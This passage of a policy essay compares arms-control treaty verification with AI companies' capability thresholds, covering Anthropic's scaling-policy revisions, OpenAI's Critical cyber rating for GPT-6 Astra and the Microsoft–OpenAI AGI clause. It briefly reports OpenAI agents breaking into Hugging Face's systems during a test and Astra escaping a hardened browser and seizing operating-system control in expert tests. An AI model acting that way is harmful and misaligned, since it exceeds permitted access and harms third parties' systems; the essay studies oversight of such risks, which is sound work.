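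*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) explains that "zero yield" in practice means no self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. In such a reaction, each splitting atom causes more than one other to split on average. If the average is 0.9, a reaction that starts with 1,000 splits dies out after about 10,000 in total. If it is 1.1, the hundredth generation alone has nearly 14 million. The limit is physically precise, but nobody can see from outside whether a small experiment in a tunnel crossed it. The treaty's monitoring network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, although seismologists can detect smaller ones near well-studied test sites.

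American accusations have concerned explosions below that level. In 2019, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was "probably" carrying out low-yield tests, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. When a reporter asked whether Russia was testing or had only prepared a site where it could, the director would say only that Russia had the capability, according to a policy paper by the Arms Control Association.

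In February 2026, the United States went further and accused China of a specific explosion on 22 June 2020. It said China had set off the bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the signal, a technique called decoupling. China called the charge "completely groundless".

The evidence made public so far doesn't settle whether China carried out a nuclear test. American officials cite a magnitude 2.75 event that a station in Kazakhstan recorded, and they place it at China's Lop Nur test site. The head of the treaty organisation said its network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart but couldn't identify the cause. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) notes that the organisation's coordinates are more than 100 kilometres from the test site. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found the signal consistent with either an explosion or a small earthquake,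 and put its size at 3 to 15 tons. A cavity in rock can weaken a signal by a factor of 20 to 40, so an explosion in one could have had a yield of 60 to 600 tons.

A definition would have helped very little with the charge against China, because the two governments disagree about what happened, not what the words mean. An explosion of 60 tons is forbidden on any plausible reading, and the American official who made the accusation said China had hidden its tests because it knew they broke its commitments. A definition would matter more in Russia's case, where the alleged tests may have been so small that someone could dispute whether they were explosions.

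An inspection might settle the question, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), but it still needed ratification from several others, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In October 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russian officials proposed preparing for tests of their own. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief warning that any resumption of testing could start an arms race.

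The United States set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada on 30 September 2026 to get better at detecting small nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026), the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons programme. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the kind of test that China allegedly carried out.

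### Different wording, different failures

| Limit | Wording | Could the other side measure it? | What the parties disagreed about | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Heavy" missiles | Vague | Yes | What the word covered | A definition after seven years |
| Launchers to dismantle | Precise | Yes | Very little | An admission and repairs within months |
| "ABM mode" | Vague | Partly | What the activity was for | The activity stopped |
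| 150 kilotons | Precise | Only roughly | How big the tests were | Nine years of accusations, then a new protocol |
| Any nuclear explosion | Undefined, usually read as zero | Not if small | Whether a test took place | No settlement by late 2026 |

The Americans had instruments good enough to see what the Soviet Union had done, but the wording was too vague for them to call it a breach. They had relied on their own reading of it and lost out. Better satellites wouldn't have helped, because only a new agreement could supply the missing definition, and by then the SS-19 was in service and the Soviet Union could bargain to keep it.

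The limit was precise but the instrument was poor, so both governments knew what was forbidden but not whether it had happened. A country that used its full allowance appeared to have exceeded the limit about half the time. Scientists could reduce that problem without renegotiating the treaty, but only if both governments supplied the data, and a government that disliked the treaty had a reason to withhold it. The argument therefore still became political despite the precise wording, but it was about a correction factor that few voters or legislators could judge.

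The SA-5 case suggests that precise terms are not always better. The Americans could not prove a violation with a vague clause, but they could use it to start a discussion, which was all they needed. An AI agreement could similarly use a vague clause for complaints, discussed in a private forum, and keep exact terms for anything that leads to punishment. This would work only while the parties wanted the agreement to last.

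### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Arms control treaties limited things that are easier to count than AI capabilities. By about 1966, American planners had shifted their attention from missiles to launchers because satellites could see launchers more easily. A launcher is a large hole in the ground that takes a long time to build, and seismometers detect nuclear tests from thousands of kilometres away. Someone can copy a trained AI model in minutes, and training one produces no comparable signal. The comparison with arms control works best for large data centres and the chips inside them, and worst for a finished model's abilities.

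Nuclear tests and AI evaluations also differ in how they can be calibrated. The argument over Soviet yields could be resolved because a kiloton is the same amount of energy in Nevada and Kazakhstan, and either government could announce the true size of an explosion to correct the other's formula. Evaluators can do something similar for training compute. But they have no AI system with a known level of danger to check a test against, so a dispute over how dangerous a system is could continue after everyone had shared their data.

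AI also changes much faster than missiles did. The definition of a heavy missile came seven years late, but the SS-19 was still the missile that mattered. If algorithms improve as fast as the MIRI draft assumes, a compute limit that took seven years to negotiate would be about 2,000 times too high for the capability it was meant to cap when it was signed.

Finally, the governments that signed these treaties owned the weapons, whereas private companies own the leading AI systems in the United States. Two commissioners meeting privately in Geneva could settle a complaint about a radar because their governments could order it switched off. An American commissioner who promised to limit a company's training run would need a law or the company's consent to keep the promise. Private ownership does have one advantage for verification, because with the right law a court can order a company to hand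 over its training logs, while no court could have ordered the Soviet Union to disclose the yields of its tests.

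## How AI companies have applied their own thresholds

An AI company that tests a model against its own safety framework writes the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed them. Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes applied extra safeguards before they were sure a model needed them, rather than interpreting vague wording in their own favour. But Anthropic has also rewritten the policy that made such safeguards compulsory.

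### Descriptions and benchmarks

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, and twenty had made the Seoul commitments. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, and eight contained conditions for halting development.

Most of the thresholds are descriptions. The table compares how five companies describe a model that could help someone with limited skills make a biological weapon.

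| Company | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "Significantly help" | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Novices with a relevant technical background | "Meaningful" assistance | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
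| Microsoft | People with, for example, a science degree | "Meaningful uplift" | Not stated |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology | Enough to develop a weapon | Not stated |

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the comparison in the last column. If a company measured a model's help against the best tools already on sale, each new model might add only a little to the last, and none would count as giving "meaningful" help. OpenAI avoids this by always comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

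Microsoft defends descriptive thresholds because, it says, they offer "important flexibility" while people are still learning how to assess the risks. xAI and Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, rely much more on benchmarks. Magic promised to run a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once a model scored above 50 per cent on a public collection of programming problems. In 2025 xAI set a rule that a model could answer no more than one in 20 requests it was supposed to refuse. Both numbers are precise, but neither measures how dangerous a model is. Magic's determines which models get further testing, and xAI's measures how well a safeguard works, so a model of any ability could meet it.

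Some laws now require thresholds but let companies set the level. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they define theirs. The code of practice accompanying the EU's AI Act calls for "measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

Anthropic has made some of its descriptions more exact. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for new kinds of biological or chemical weapon, which applies to a model that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Footnotes explain that such a team might have millions of dollars, that "a small number" of experts means hundreds, and that "otherwise" means with the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must be able to cause a catastrophe at least comparable to COVID-19. These notes prevent several possible disputes, but an assessor still has to decide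 whether a model can do an expert's job.

### Anthropic's decisions under doubt

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. The company defined the second and third levels in detail and left the higher ones open until it knew more.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards (ASL-3). It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help an amateur make a weapon, though it hadn't established that the model could. The policy then in force required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Anthropic added filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and strengthened its protection against theft of the model.

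The evidence didn't become much clearer afterwards. Anthropic (2026) writes that its models now pass most biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

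Doubt about the model led Anthropic to apply ASL-3 safeguards early, but the company had just made the level's security standard easier to meet. According to its log of policy changes, it amended a footnote that same month so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

AI research raised the same difficulty. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because of this difficulty, it had promised when it released the previous model to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. That duty,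 at least, didn't depend on settling borderline cases.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The old policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps capability thresholds, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

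Anthropic gives three reasons. First, it found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, which made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company might need outside help to provide the safeguards for higher levels. For example, the research organisation RAND describes a standard of security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

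The last reason would have applied even if the thresholds had been perfectly precise. If a test had clearly shown that a model was over the threshold, Anthropic would still have been bound by its promise either to provide security it couldn't build or to stop while its competitors continued. It could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to provide, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Ambiguity made the problem worse, because a clear result might have brought in governments and competitors, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise.

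Anthropic still has a duty to delay in one case. If it has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must delay development and release as needed until it can make that argument or loses its lead. The company thinks a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace.

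Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is more sympathetic, concluding that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But it warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz's objection and GovAI's conclusion both seem right. Anthropic announced the change before it reached the higher levels, which is better than quietly deciding that no model ever crossed them. But anyone who had relied on the old commitment learned that the company could withdraw it.

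Precise promises had also led to revisions. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. It had also promised a safety margin covering a sixfold increase in scale, but changed that promise because its methods couldn't predict abilities well enough to establish the margin. An outsider could easily identify the missed deadline because the promise gave an exact length of time.

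### What counts as doubling

By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy, five of them that year. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on updated thresholds for AI research and new weapons.

In Version 3.0, Anthropic's threshold for AI research was whether AI could compress two years of progress from the period 2018 to 2024 into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the speed at which AI improves or doubling how much researchers get done. Five weeks later, Anthropic specified that it meant the speed of improvement. Redwood Research estimated that making researchers' work go four times as fast would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. A company in that position would be well above the threshold if it measured researchers' output, but below it if it measured the speed of improvement.

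Under version 3.4, the threshold can be crossed in two ways. The models could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or progress could double for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with AI automating research. Anthropic explains doubling with an example in which a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, or ninefold progress in total. Two such years bring 9², or 81-fold, progress, so progress has doubled if that much happens in one year. METR's figure of 1.97 would correspond to 9¹·⁹⁷, or about 76-fold. Brinsa reports that METR thought describing such a result as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

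The baseline is harder to settle. Progress must be twice as fast as both the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much and the rate it would now expect without AI's help. METR's estimate that progress is 1.9 times as fast uses a historical rate as the baseline. If METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration is right, progress without AI would be about 1.18 times the historical rate, and current progress would be only about 1.6 times as fast as that. Anthropic would then be close to the threshold when compared with the historical rate, but well short when compared with the rate expected without AI. Nobody can observe how fast the company would have improved its models without AI, so more data can't fully settle the second comparison.

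Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a model has crossed this threshold. Crossing it would oblige Anthropic to obtain an outside review if it had removed important information from its public Risk Report. It could also trigger the duty to delay if Anthropic were clearly ahead. The company therefore has something to gain from deciding that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, though it voluntarily let METR review its evidence.

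Anthropic has so far decided that none of its models has met the threshold. In July 2026 it wrote that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers. It reached the same overall conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November, days after METR published its estimate. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes the conclusion about Mythos 5.2. He thinks that borderline ratings depend on "vibes" but that most turn out well.

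Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold for new weapons, but asks what result would have put it above. In one exercise, teams used the model to plan work on viruses that infect bacteria, and no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The low scores look reassuring, but Anthropic hadn't said what score would have changed the rating.

### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

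OpenAI has used capability levels since December 2023. In its current framework, "High" means a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" means it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

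OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High level in biology. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a model that could use a computer, as High, though it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in GPT-6 Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and monitored all use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the first Critical rating, and the company released the model two days later.

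A model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- It finds previously unknown flaws and develops working attacks, at every level of severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.
- It plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI relied on benchmarks and tests led by experts. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections when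 the browser opened a file. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but it doesn't settle what "many" means. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have argued that one browser and one operating system aren't "many" critical systems. OpenAI considered the evidence as a whole and chose the stricter rating, so it didn't use the vague wording as a loophole.

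The rating didn't stop the release either, because the framework allows a Critical model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In tests of whether it could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI added further layers of protection and limited who could use the most advanced cyber abilities. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also monitored the model whenever it used tools, which took significant computing power. But OpenAI didn't name a minimum refusal rate for release, so outsiders can more easily check that the safeguards improved than that they were sufficient.

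The threshold caused only part of the delay. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. It held back some larger training runs for longer while it raised its security standards. OpenAI's account doesn't specify how much of the delay came from the break-in and how much from the uncertain rating.

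### When doubt leads to caution

In these cases doubt led to safeguards partly because the companies put the burden of proof on themselves. Anthropic's rule was to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise, and that rule would work equally well if the threshold were an exact pass mark on a noisy test. An exact threshold could have brought the biology safeguards in sooner, because a model that reached a set pass mark on Anthropic's quick tests would have crossed the threshold without any argument about what "significantly help" meant.

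Whether a company applies safeguards also depends on their cost. Suppose a company would lose 100 if it released a dangerous model without safeguards, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its new model is dangerous. Safeguards that cost 10 are worth having, because they avoid an expected loss of 50. Safeguards that cost 80 are worth having only if the chance of danger is above 80 per cent. If they cost 120, the company would rather change its policy than apply them, even if it were certain that the model had crossed the threshold.

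Anthropic's record mostly fits this pattern. It says it could provide ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, and it did so before it had proof that they were needed. The old policy's higher levels would have cost far more, and Anthropic replaced that policy before any model reached them. OpenAI could manage a delay of a few weeks for Astra, but nobody yet knows what it would do if adequate safeguards took two years.

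A decision from September 2026 fits less well. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold for new weapons. Crossing the threshold would mainly have required Anthropic to extend existing protections to more uses of the model, which doesn't sound like a severe burden. The public wording doesn't show whether Anthropic had less doubt than in 2025 or had become less willing to treat doubt as a reason to act.

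Companies can also be cautious when no threshold applies. Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public in 2026 because of its cyber abilities, although its policy didn't require this, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an online summary. Even Version 3.4 of the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Such decisions suggest that executives' worries and their concern for the company's reputation explain part of the caution that seems to come from a framework.

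### What the frameworks oblige companies to do

A company can make good decisions that its framework doesn't require. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) classified what OpenAI's text demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows. They then compared the risks the framework covers with a large catalogue of AI risks compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

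One analysis of OpenAI's framework found that it requests evaluation of only a small minority of the catalogued risks, encourages the company to release systems with a "Medium" ability to enable severe harm, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones. This method is good at finding gaps between what a document appears to promise and what it requires, but it can't predict how a company will behave. In August 2026, OpenAI did more than the framework required. But its leaders made that choice, and different leaders could use the same text to justify doing less.

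*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that adopted the best existing practice from every framework would reach only 52 per cent. Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or specified a capability at which it would pause development.

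A company with a low score may still be careful, since scores depend partly on written detail and a company may do more than it writes down. The standard is also demanding for such a young industry. Still, a missing pausing point is a serious gap in a document meant to explain when a company would stop.

The companies' main defence is that they don't yet know enough to be exact. Anthropic writes that it can't give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It therefore asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, but admits that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. It thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. Anthropic thus answers the complaint that companies should have specified everything already, but concedes the critics'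 point that, for now, companies mostly judge themselves.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI contract

Microsoft and OpenAI tried to use a capability threshold in a commercial contract, where vague wording could cost one of them billions of dollars. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, it received rights to OpenAI's technology, except for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI described AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it.

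The phrase "most economically valuable work" leaves many systems borderline, and OpenAI had a stake in how they were classified because declaring AGI would let it keep its best technology from Microsoft, its largest investor. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed the year before to define AGI as a system that could generate about $100 billion in profit. The dollar figure is precise, but deciding whether a system could reach it requires a forecast. The test also measures commercial success more than ability, since a highly capable system sold at a low price might never meet it, while a less capable one with no competitors might.

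By 2025 the clause had become a major issue in the companies' talks about restructuring OpenAI. In October they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also reduced the consequences of such a declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI before then, but its rights to confidential research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue still depended on the panel's decision.

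In April 2026 the companies revised the contract again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 whatever its technology achieves, up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The vague threshold had let the companies sign in 2019 without agreeing on what AGI was. Once a lot of money depended on the answer, they added a number, then an outside judge, and finally replaced the threshold for payments with a date and a cap.
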